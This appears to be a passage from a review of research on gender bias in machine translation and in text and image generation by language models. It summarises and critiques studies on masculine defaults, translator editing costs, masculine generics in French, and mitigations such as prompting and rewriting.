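The tests have become more varied. WinoMT's sentences follow templates, and some allow more than one reading. MuST-SHE uses sentences from TED talks and MT-GenEval uses Wikipedia, and both check any gendered word, not only job titles. *GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) introduced a set of entirely ambiguous sentences. However, 118 of the 133 papers tested translation one sentence at a time. This puts newer models at a disadvantage because they can process long documents, where an earlier sentence may give the person's gender.

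Errors also occur between two gendered languages. The review includes an Italian sentence in which a man recalls wanting to be *un ballerino sexy* (a sexy dancer, masculine) since he was a boy. The Italian article and noun both mark the gender, but in August 2024, DeepL and Google Translate used the feminine form in German. ChatGPT and Gemini kept the masculine. One possible explanation is that some programs translate through English, where "dancer" has no gender.

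### The default before the context

A model can produce a correct translation without using the pronoun in the source sentence. If it always writes "nurse" in the feminine, it will be right whenever the nurse is a woman. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) therefore introduced minimal pair accuracy, which gives credit only if the model gets both the "he" and the "she" version of a sentence right. A model that ignored the pronoun and always chose the most likely translation would score zero.

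In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) added a measure of the default itself, which they call prior bias. They replaced "he" and "she" in WinoMT with "they" and calculated the share of masculine forms among the translations with a recognisable gender. They translated from English into Italian with three decoder-only models, each with 7 billion parameters. Most chatbots use this design, in which a single network continues the text it receives. TowerBase is Llama 2 further trained on multilingual and translated text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase instruction-tuned on translation tasks.

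| Model | Masculine forms with "they" | Correct with a male pronoun | Correct with a female pronoun | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.3% | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 85.6% | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 75.2% | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% |

Further training on translations made almost no difference, but instruction tuning more than doubled accuracy for women. Accuracy for men fell by several points, so part of the gain came from the model writing feminine forms more often. Minimal pair accuracy also rose, which shows that the model relied more on the pronoun too. Older translation systems with separate parts for reading and writing scored between 6.1% (OPUS-MT) and 38.5% (mBART) on this measure, so the newer design has no clear advantage.

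Instruction tuning weakened the masculine default but did not narrow the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Llama 2 was right in 64.8% of stereotypical sentences and 40.1% of anti-stereotypical ones, a gap of 24.7 points. TowerInstruct was right in 75.9% and 49.7%, a gap of 26.2 points. These results suggest that the masculine default and stereotyping need separate remedies.

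Manna and colleagues also examined the models' attention weights, which control how much each earlier word contributes when the model generates the next one. The weight on the female pronoun rose most between Llama 2 and TowerBase, but the output barely changed until instruction tuning. They suggest that the model learned to find the cue in the first stage and to use it during instruction tuning. The evidence is only a correlation, as they acknowledge, because they did not alter the weights to test their effect on the output.

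Llama 2 dates from 2023, and much larger models may do better, though ChatGPT still made such errors in September 2025. It translated a housekeeper referred to as "he" with the feminine *la governante* and a farmer referred to as "she" with the masculine *il contadino*. The masculine default also appears when single words are translated. In *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (2025), Google Translate gave masculine Italian forms for 91 of 157 gender-neutral English words and feminine forms for 32.

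### From Basque into Spanish and French

Basque has no gendered pronouns, so a translator from Basque often has even fewer clues to a person's gender than one from English. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) adapted WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences in which the jobs are gender-neutral. They had 15 systems translate the sentences into Spanish, and 14 of those systems also translate them into French. They compared the share of feminine forms for each job with women's share of that job in the Basque Country, using data from the public employment service.

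The table gives the correlations for seven of the systems, including a newer version of Latxa, the Llama model adapted to Basque.

| System | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| NLLB-200 (3.3B) | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Latxa 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Google Translate | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.16 |

A high correlation does not rule out a masculine default. If a model used the feminine for 10% of cleaners and 1% of plumbers, it would rank the two jobs in the same order as the labour statistics while translating nearly every worker as a man. Murillo and colleagues therefore used a second score, which divides the masculine share in the translations by men's share of the job and subtracts 1, so a score of zero means that the two shares match.

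All the systems favoured the masculine in both languages. The highest score in Spanish was 23.4, for housekeepers, of whom 3.5% are men. That score corresponds to about 85% masculine translations (24.4 × 3.5%). Only jobs with very few men can score that high. A job that is half male cannot score above 1 even if every translation is masculine, so the ranking is a poor guide to which jobs have the most bias. The conversion from scores to percentages is approximate, since the published Spanish score for cashiers, 6.9, is slightly above its possible maximum of 6.6.

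The masculine default was evidently stronger than the stereotype of housekeepers as women, which alone would have made most of them feminine in translation. Nurses were the one consistent exception, with slightly more feminine forms than the statistics predict.

Labour statistics are a debatable standard for judging gender in translations. *Gender bias in machine learning* uses them to classify a masculine "plumber" as reflecting a job that is 98% male in Britain, but a masculine "professor" as a stereotype, because women hold nearly half of those posts. This helps identify where a pattern comes from, but it doesn't make *el fontanero* (the plumber, masculine) a correct translation for a particular plumber whose gender is unknown.

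Murillo and colleagues also tested whether translation quality depends on the gender of the people in the source. This test went in the other direction, into Basque, and used 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences in matched masculine and feminine versions. They used two automatic metrics that compare a translation with a human one. One of these, chrF++, gives a score from 0 to 100. From Spanish, the largest chrF++ difference between masculine and feminine sentences was about half a point. Batua, a Basque translation service, scored 0.43 points higher on masculine sentences. From English, NLLB-200 scored 1.50 points higher on feminine sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.08 points higher.

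Only five of the 60 comparisons were statistically significant, and about three would be expected by chance. The evidence for an effect of the masculine generic is slightly stronger. Three systems had a significantly larger masculine advantage when the Spanish sentence used a generic such as *los parisinos* (Parisians), perhaps because the feminine plural is much rarer in their training text.

### Longer feminine forms

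A model usually splits a rare word into several tokens. *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (2023) counted the tokens in human translations of the job titles in WinoMT. Feminine forms tended to have more tokens than masculine ones, and few were a single token, probably because feminine forms are less common in the training text. The difference was smaller in Spanish, where the feminine often changes the ending instead of adding one, as in *consejero* and *consejera* (adviser).

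Extra tokens often put the feminine at only a slight disadvantage. A word's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the later tokens are often almost certain. If a model gives *consejer-* a probability of 0.5 after *la*, and the ending *-a* a probability of 0.98, the whole word has a probability of 0.49. In Spanish, the article usually shows the gender before the noun begins. French *l'* does not, so splitting could matter more in words such as *l'infirmier* and *l'infirmière* (nurse).

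The review by Savoldi and colleagues links this fragmentation to worse performance on feminine forms. The effect of fragmentation is hard to separate from the effect of rarity, because a model has fewer chances to learn a rare word however the program splits it. Training two models on the same text with different ways of splitting words would separate the two effects.

### Showing both translations

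A translation program can offer both gendered forms of an ambiguous sentence instead of guessing. Google introduced this option for some language pairs in 2018. Slator's *Bias in Machine Translation* argues that better AI alone can't solve the problem and that programs have to ask the user. This is right for ambiguous sentences, because no model can recover information missing from the source. It doesn't apply when a pronoun makes the gender clear, because a better model would make fewer errors on those sentences.

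The number of possible translations doubles with each person whose gender is unknown. "The doctor called the nurse" needs four translations, and a sentence with four such people needs 16. According to the review, realistic sentences can have more than ten possible translations, and DeepL and Google offer alternatives only for simple sentences. A separate choice for each person would be easier to use than a list of complete sentences. The existing alternatives also include only masculine and feminine forms, so they leave out non-binary people. Gender-neutral rewriting is another possibility, but it changes the wording as well as the gender.

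### What corrections cost

A translation that uses the wrong gender leaves someone else to correct it. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured this effort by asking 88 people, mostly professional translators, to correct translations from Google Translate. For each sentence, one participant edited the translation to refer to a woman and another edited it to refer to a man. The table shows the total for 250 sentences in each set edited by professionals, except for one set from TED talks.

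| Target language and source | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Sentences edited, feminine | Sentences edited, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, gender ambiguous | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 242 | 93 |
| Italian, gender ambiguous | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 243 | 70 |
| German, gender ambiguous | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, gender clear | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 | 83 |

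In Spanish, editing the feminine version took about 14 seconds more per sentence, and 97% of the sentences needed a change. When the English was ambiguous about gender, Google's output was almost always masculine, as amplification predicts. The difference between the versions was smaller when the English made the gender clear, but it did not disappear. Some edits had nothing to do with gender, so the masculine versions needed work too.

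The extra effort would be smaller in ordinary text, because every test sentence contained at least one word whose gender mattered. It could be larger for people who don't know the target language well and may not notice the error. Common automatic measures of gender bias predict this effort poorly. Across sentences, the difference in BLEU between feminine and masculine versions correlated at only −0.19 with the difference in the number of edits.

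The contract determines whether translators are paid for the extra editing that feminine versions need. For a text of 5,629 English words, the average length of the three Italian sets, Savoldi and colleagues estimated that a customer paying by the amount of editing would owe €202.63 for the feminine version and €177.30 for the masculine one, a difference of 14%. The gap depends on a price threshold, because the rate rises when edits exceed 10% of the text and the feminine version averaged 10.92%. With a flat rate per word, both versions would cost €177.30, and the translator would do the extra editing unpaid.

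## The masculine default in generated text and images

A chatbot that answers in French or Spanish has to choose a gender almost whenever it mentions people in general. In French, advice about training for a marathon will probably refer to *les coureurs* (the runners, masculine), even though the question wasn't about men. French grammar allows the term to include women. Whether such wording counts as bias depends largely on how readers interpret it. A text full of masculine generics makes women less visible if readers mostly picture men, but does little harm if they think of women just as readily.

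### How readers interpret masculine generics

In *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted*, Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues (2008) tested readers of French, German and English. Participants read a sentence about a group, then decided whether a second sentence, which mentioned some of the men or some of the women in the group, was a sensible continuation. In an example from *Can grammar be sexist?* (Jarrett, 2008), social workers walk through a station and several of the women aren't wearing coats. The French version used *assistants sociaux*, a masculine plural. If readers understood it as generic, they should have accepted continuations about women as readily as continuations about men.

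English readers' answers followed stereotypes, associating beauticians with women and politicians with men. French and German readers tended to associate every kind of group with men, even beauticians, and took longer to accept the sentences about women.

Different people took the test in each language, so cultural differences might have affected the results. A later experiment, described in *The masculine form in grammatically gendered languages and its multiple interpretations* (Gygax, Sato and colleagues, 2021), largely rules this out by testing people who spoke both French and English. The same people relied on stereotypes when they read in English and leaned towards a male interpretation when they read in French. The switch was stronger in participants who were more proficient in their second language.

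In other French experiments, participants judged whether a relative, such as a brother or sister, could belong to a group such as *musiciens* (musicians, masculine). The table shows how often they said yes.

| Experiment | Male relatives | Female relatives |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, masculine group nouns only | 95% | 59% |
| 2008, feminine group nouns also in the list | 95% | 48% |
| 2012, before a reminder of the generic meaning | 95% | 58% |
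| 2012, after the reminder | 98% | 95% |

The reminder nearly closed the gap, but participants still took longer to accept women than men. In another experiment, the researchers gave no reminder and instead made most of the pairs about women. Participants then accepted women more often, and about as quickly as men. Repeated examples therefore seem to change the default more thoroughly than an explanation does.

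More recent work mostly agrees. Doyen and Todirascu cite a 2024 experiment by Glim, Körner and Rummer in which masculine generics interfered with the brain's processing of references to women. *Resolving conflicts during sentence processing in L1 and L2* lists similar results for several languages, including Spanish and Norwegian. However, *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men*, which is about Polish, cites two articles with null results.

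### Whether the masculine is neutral

The experiments partly support the Spanish and French academies' view that the masculine is a neutral default. Participants accepted a sister as one of the *musiciens* in 58% of answers, so the masculine does have a generic meaning. German readers also object less to *Der Lehrer ist meine Schwester* ("The teacher is my sister", with a masculine noun) than to *Die Lehrerin ist mein Bruder* ("The teacher is my brother", with a feminine noun), as one would expect if the masculine is the less specific form. But a fully neutral form would suit sisters as well as brothers, and participants accepted brothers in 95% of answers.

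Even a reader who applied the academies' rule perfectly could reasonably show some preference for men. French uses the feminine for a group known to contain only women, so a masculine plural usually excludes such groups. In groups of three people, each equally likely to be a man or a woman, half of the members are men on average. Leaving out the all-female groups, which are one in eight, raises the average to 57%. The effect shrinks quickly as groups get larger, though, and it can't explain the answers about relatives, because a sister can belong to any mixed group of musicians.

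Gygax and colleagues attribute the preference to learning. Children learn by about age six that masculine forms refer to boys and men, and they learn the generic use later. Adults also keep encountering the specific meaning, since someone who points out *le chirurgien* (the surgeon, masculine) normally means a man. This explanation is compatible with the academies' account of grammar, because the masculine can be the default in agreement rules and still make people think of men. The dispute is partly about whether "neutral" should describe the masculine's role in grammar or its effect on what people think of.

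Masculine forms are only one reason that readers think of men. *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*, a 2025 review, reports that people often assume an unspecified person is a man even when the wording is neutral, as in "the applicant". Finnish and Turkish pronouns also have a male bias, although they do not mark gender.

Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet (2023), in *Neutral is not fair enough*, found the same tendency in French with nouns that don't show gender, such as *l'élève* (the student), where the noun and the shortened article are the same for men and women. They followed each of 22 such nouns, chosen because they had no strong gender stereotype, with a sentence that began with *il* (he) or *elle* (she). Readers still favoured *il*, although 44 of the 47 participants were women. Replacing masculine generics with unmarked nouns would therefore probably weaken the male interpretation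 but not eliminate it.

### Masculine generics in French answers

Doyen and Todirascu measured how often chatbots use masculine generics in French when a prompt is not about anyone in particular. They proceeded in five steps:

1. They compiled a database of 16,652 French nouns for people from dictionaries and other word lists.
2. They took prompts from four existing collections and removed those that might refer to a specific person, for example because they contained a name, the word *qui* (who) or a phrase such as "my teacher".
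3. They divided the rest into prompts without a masculine generic, of which they used 10,000, and 4,556 prompts with one.
4. They sent the prompts to six models and discarded answers about specific men.
5. They searched the remaining answers for nouns in the database, and had GPT-4o mini check whether each one referred to a person in its context.

The last step is necessary because many French nouns have a second meaning. *Facteur*, for example, can mean a mail carrier or a factor. GPT-4o mini agreed well with the labels two people gave 2,013 nouns by hand (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This check covers only whether a noun refers to a person, not the harder judgement of whether a masculine noun is generic.

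A typical prompt without a generic is about how some medicines cause weight gain, while one with a generic is about what it takes to become a *sauveteur* (lifeguard, masculine). The table shows the percentage of answers that contained a masculine generic. The last two rows are for answers written by people, which the team compared only with the first set.

| Source of answers | No generic in prompt, all answers | No generic in prompt, answers that mention people | Generic in prompt, all answers | Generic in prompt, answers that mention people |
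|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 74% | 81% | 94% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 28% | 72% | 85% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 76% | 75% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27% | 72% | 72% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27% | 69% | 79% | 94% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 76% | 80% | 96% |
| French Wikipedia users | 31% | 73% | – | – |
| Open Assistant contributors | 23% | 74% | – | – |

On average, the models used masculine generics in 27.57% of answers when the prompt contained none and in 78.55% when it did contain them. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current chatbots may behave differently.

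The difference between the two averages exaggerates how much a generic in the prompt changes a model's wording. A question about medicines can often be answered without mentioning anyone, but a question about lifeguards can't. Dividing the first column by the second shows that about 38% of the answers to the first set of prompts mentioned people, compared with about 83% for the second set. If the models had mentioned people more often but kept the same wording when they did, the rate would have risen from 28% to about 61% (0.83 × 73%). The remaining 18 points or so come from a higher rate among answers that mention people. Some of this increase is repetition, since an answer about becoming a *sauveteur* will probably use the word again.

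The same division explains why the Open Assistant contributors have the lowest overall rate. They mentioned people in only 31% of their answers. When they did, they used masculine generics about as often as the models, and the study found no reliable difference between models and people on this measure. As a share of all nouns for people, masculine generics were slightly more common in the two human collections (61% and 65%) than in the models' answers (54% to 59%).

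Doyen and Todirascu conclude that the models don't differ reliably from each other, but their own 95% intervals suggest one exception. Among answers that mention people, the interval for Claude 3 Haiku (67.4% to 70.8%) lies entirely below those for GPT-4o mini, Gemini and Ministral. The filtering also left different numbers of answers for each model, from 3,432 for Mistral Small 3 to 7,221 for Claude 3 Haiku, so small differences between models may come from the mix of questions.

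The list of the most frequent "generics" suggests some overcounting. It starts with words such as *professionnel* (professional), *utilisateur* (user) and *ami* (friend), but also includes *homme* (usually "man") and *parent*. *Homme* can mean humankind, as "man" once did in English, but it is not generic in a phrase such as *les hommes et les femmes* (men and women). *Parents* is the ordinary French word for a mother and father, and many readers would consider it neutral.

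The models rarely avoided the masculine by naming both genders. In answers to prompts without generics, inclusive forms such as *il ou elle* (he or she) appeared less than 1% of the time. Llama 3 used them most, often by adding a feminine ending in brackets, as in *vendeur(euse)* (seller). It sometimes formed the ending incorrectly or added it to a word for a thing. No model used newer pronouns such as *iel*, a French counterpart of singular "they", except to explain them. Neutral nouns, especially *personne* (person), were more common, appearing in 9% to 13% of answers.

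When the prompt contained a generic, neutral nouns fell from 15–18% to 5–9% of all nouns for people, so users can influence the wording they get back. The comparison with human text gives no sign that these models use the masculine generic more than French writers do, and they mostly follow the convention in their training text.

### Stories, workplace dialogues and media scripts

Stories usually have specific characters, so the rule that mixed groups take the masculine can't explain why a model would make most of its characters men. A gendered language doesn't force a model to write mostly about men either, since some of the models that Derner and Batistič tested in Czech and Slovenian came close to parity.

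In *Cross-Lingual Gender Bias in LLMs through Workplace Scenario Simulations* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini wrote 4,050 French, German and Russian dialogues about employees, covering promotions, new colleagues and awards. The instructions were in English, and two of the three kinds of instruction referred to the employee as "they", so the models had to choose a gender in the target language. Masculine forms made up about 60% of the gender markers in the dialogues.

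This figure is hard to interpret. The program counted articles, adjectives and other gendered words, on the assumption that nearly all referred to the employee. But a French dialogue about a promotion also contains words such as *le poste* (the position) and *une équipe* (a team), whose articles don't indicate anyone's gender. In the Spanish parliamentary text that Derner and colleagues analysed, 53% of all nouns and pronouns were masculine, and most of them referred to things. A share of 60% could therefore reflect a strong or a weak preference for male employees, depending on how many of the counted words describe people.

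Another result from the same dialogues is also a reason for caution. In a sample of 810 dialogues, GPT-4o attributed expertise to women more often than to men in all three languages. In French, for example, the figures were 58% for women and 40% for men. If the expert was usually the employee under discussion, many of those employees must have been women. Men held authority more often than women in the French dialogues (38% against 29%), which the paper compares to the glass ceiling. However, the authority figure may just be the manager, and GPT-4o had also been given the percentage of women in each job.

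Comparisons between models are more reliable within one language because the grammar is the same. In French dialogues about awards, 76% of GPT-4o's markers were masculine, compared with 59% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 58% for o4-mini. In German, the three models were within two percentage points of each other on the same task.

Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, compared models' answers about gender roles with the content they generate. They asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks, then put the same question to eight models, including GPT-5.1. They also asked the models for a film, podcast, video or image featuring a person in each role, without mentioning gender, and recorded the main character's gender.

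When asked directly, the general-purpose models tracked the local survey closely, with an average correlation of 0.81. When they wrote media, they chose men much more often:

| Measure, averaged over the 22 roles | Share of men |
|---|---|
| Direct questions | 44% |
| Generated media | 66% |
| Film and television, according to earlier research | about 75% |

The largest change was for cooks, from 16% to 79% male. The first figure comes from converting answers such as "most often women" into percentages, so the comparison is approximate. But the shift towards men persisted when the researchers scored both tests on the same three-point scale. The models evidently had information about local gender roles that they did not use when inventing a character. One plausible reason is that they learned from scripts and stories in which most characters are men.

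The shift towards men varied widely with the language of the prompt. It was small and not statistically significant with English prompts about India, Kenya and Nigeria. It was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but absent in Hausa.

These differences don't follow grammatical gender. Hindi and Hausa have masculine and feminine nouns, while Yoruba has no grammatical gender and Swahili's noun classes are unrelated to sex. If gendered grammar caused the shift, it should appear in Hindi and Hausa but not in Yoruba or Swahili. Four languages are too few to rule out a contribution from grammar, especially since models were probably trained on very different amounts of text in each. But the result for Yoruba shows that a strong male default can arise in a language without masculine nouns.

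A comparison of two models suggests that training text has a large influence. UlizaLlama3 and N-ATLaS share a base design and were adapted to African languages. N-ATLaS shifted towards men, while UlizaLlama3 was the only model to shift towards women, though slightly. Its developers had trained it on conversations dominated by pregnant women and new mothers.

### Words whose gender contradicts the stereotype

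If an image generator draws a man for French *le docteur*, the reason could be the masculine noun or the stereotype that doctors are men. *Beyond Content* (Saeed, Raza and colleagues, 2025) separates the two using words whose grammatical gender contradicts the stereotype. *Une sentinelle* (a guard) is feminine, although most people picture a guard as a man. A picture of a woman would suggest that grammar influenced the model, while a picture of a man would suggest that the stereotype prevailed. An English prompt about a guard provides a baseline because it carries the same stereotype without the feminine noun.

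The team chose 40 such words in each of five languages: French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. They put each word into four prompts that asked for a picture of one person, and included English and Chinese versions of each prompt. Three models each generated four images for every prompt, 28,800 in total. Three other models classified the person in each image as male, female or neither, and the team used the majority label.

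Masculine words produced men in 73% of the images with a clear gender, compared with 22% for the English versions. Feminine words had a much smaller effect. According to the paper's summary, the share of women was 38%, compared with 28% in English. However, its detailed results give an English average of about 35%, which fits the 3-point increase that Saeed and colleagues report elsewhere.

The averages below, calculated from those detailed results, show that the models also behaved differently.

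| Image model | Men, masculine words | Men, same words in English | Women, feminine words | Women, same words in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 82% | 14% | 36% | 22% |
| Ideogram v3 | 68% | 14% | 42% | 32% |
| DALL-E 3 | 71% | 40% | 35% | 49% |

With DALL-E 3, feminine words produced fewer women than the English prompts did. Saeed and colleagues suggest that developers have worked harder to reduce bias in English. This would raise the share of women in the English images and make feminine words look ineffective by comparison. Feminine words raised the share of women by 18 percentage points over the Chinese prompts, which supports this explanation.

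A rough calculation can separate the effect of a noun's gender from a general tendency to draw men. Suppose that the noun's gender shifts the images by *g* points towards the matching gender, and that switching from English to a gendered language shifts them by *m* points towards men. Masculine words then gain g + m and feminine words gain g − m:

g + m = 51
g − m = 3

This gives g = 27 and m = 24. With Chinese as the baseline, the gains are about 42 and 18 points, so g = 30 and m = 12. The estimate of g, the effect of the noun's gender, is similar with both baselines, but the estimate of m, the general shift towards men, is half as large with Chinese. These numbers are only a guide, because the calculation assumes that the two effects add up and because the masculine and feminine nouns are different words.

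The prompts may have contributed to the asymmetry. The feminine French version contained several words that agreed with the noun, such as *seule* (single) and *engagée* (engaged), but ended in *par un humain* (by a human), which is masculine. That ending could have pushed the images towards men for both masculine and feminine nouns. Because the noun and the words agreeing with it appeared together, the study also cannot show which of them the models responded to.

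Some of the words are also poor tests of the idea. Spanish *boxeadora* means a female boxer, so a picture of a woman is correct. French *commérage* means gossipy talk, while English "gossip" can also mean a person who gossips, typically imagined as a woman. In such cases, the English prompt differs in meaning as well as grammar. The overall effect for masculine words is too large for a few bad examples to explain, but the smaller effect for feminine words is less certain. The images show only how the three models behaved in April 2025.

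The result is compatible with the evidence that Spanish writers don't describe bridges and keys differently because of their nouns' gender. An image generator has to give a person some visible gender, and in most sentences about people a feminine article does indicate a woman. A model that applies this usually reliable pattern to *une sentinelle* makes an error because the article there doesn't indicate the person's gender.

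### Instructions and automatic rewriting

Instructions and rewriting can change a model's output without retraining. The simplest approach is to add a standing instruction to write neutrally. Doyen and Todirascu describe a German test by Schmidt and Hess, *Tackling the Generic Masculine* (2026), which used another model to rate how neutral the answers were. A strict instruction to use gender-neutral language produced substantially more neutral and mixed forms than a standard instruction did.

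Instructions about whom to write about are less dependable. Kazemi and colleagues repeated their requests for media with three different additions:

- a request for balanced representation of genders;
- a request to match the real demographics of the role in that country;
- a request not to default to a male main character.

The first and third requests made seven of the eight models overshoot towards women. For GPT-5.1, the correlation with the local survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with the first request and −0.09 with the third, so the roles that people associated with women no longer had more female characters. The request for realistic demographics avoided the overshoot but did not reliably improve the results, although the models had answered direct questions about those demographics fairly well.

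Low agreement with the survey isn't necessarily a failure, since a correlation near zero may be what a user wants when they ask for a story that departs from local stereotypes. An instruction to use neutral language has a clearer goal, because it doesn't have to change who appears in the text.

Automatic rewriting corrects an answer after the model has generated it. *GeNRe*, an earlier French system by Doyen and Todirascu, replaces masculine plurals with collective nouns. The rest of the sentence then has to change too, so *les soldats sont fatigués* ("the soldiers are tired") becomes *l'armée est fatiguée* ("the army is tired"), with a singular verb and a feminine adjective. Researchers have also built rewriting tools for Italian, including one for formal communications.

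A rewriting program can make mistakes at several points. It first has to recognise that a noun refers to people and that its masculine form is generic. The study of French answers suggests that a language model does the first well. The second is harder, because neutralising a sentence about an all-male team would remove correct information. The program can also make errors when repairing agreement, as the Spanish program by Zmigrod and colleagues did. Even a grammatical rewrite can change the meaning, for example by replacing "some tired soldiers" with "a tired army".

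The choice of replacement also matters. Spinelli and colleagues found that contracted double forms such as *un·e élève*, in which a raised dot adds the feminine ending, produced more balanced interpretations than unmarked nouns. This makes sense if readers assume an unspecified person is a man, because a double form explicitly mentions women. In an earlier French experiment that they describe, people asked to name possible prime ministers named almost three times as many women when the question used *candidat/candidate* instead of *candidat* alone.

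The advantage over neutral wording is uncertain, however. In another French experiment, four kinds of gender-fair wording worked about equally well, with readers estimating that between 49.1% and 50.0% of a group were women. Spinelli and colleagues point out that estimating a percentage may be too crude a task to reveal small differences. Their own method, which measures response times, is more sensitive.

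Critics also object that gender-fair language is harder to understand. Friedrich and Krenz (2025), in *Comprehensibility of gender-fair language in German-language video lectures*, showed 272 people a lecture that used either masculine forms or newer inclusive ones, with a star in writing and a short pause in speech. They found no statistically significant effect on ratings of the lecture's clarity or appeal. Ratings can miss small increases in effort, though. Nadal and Bove (2024) tracked the eye movements of 88 Spanish speakers in Colombia who read pairs such as *los políticos y políticas* (male and female politicians), and found that gender endings significantly affected reading effort at one stage of processing.
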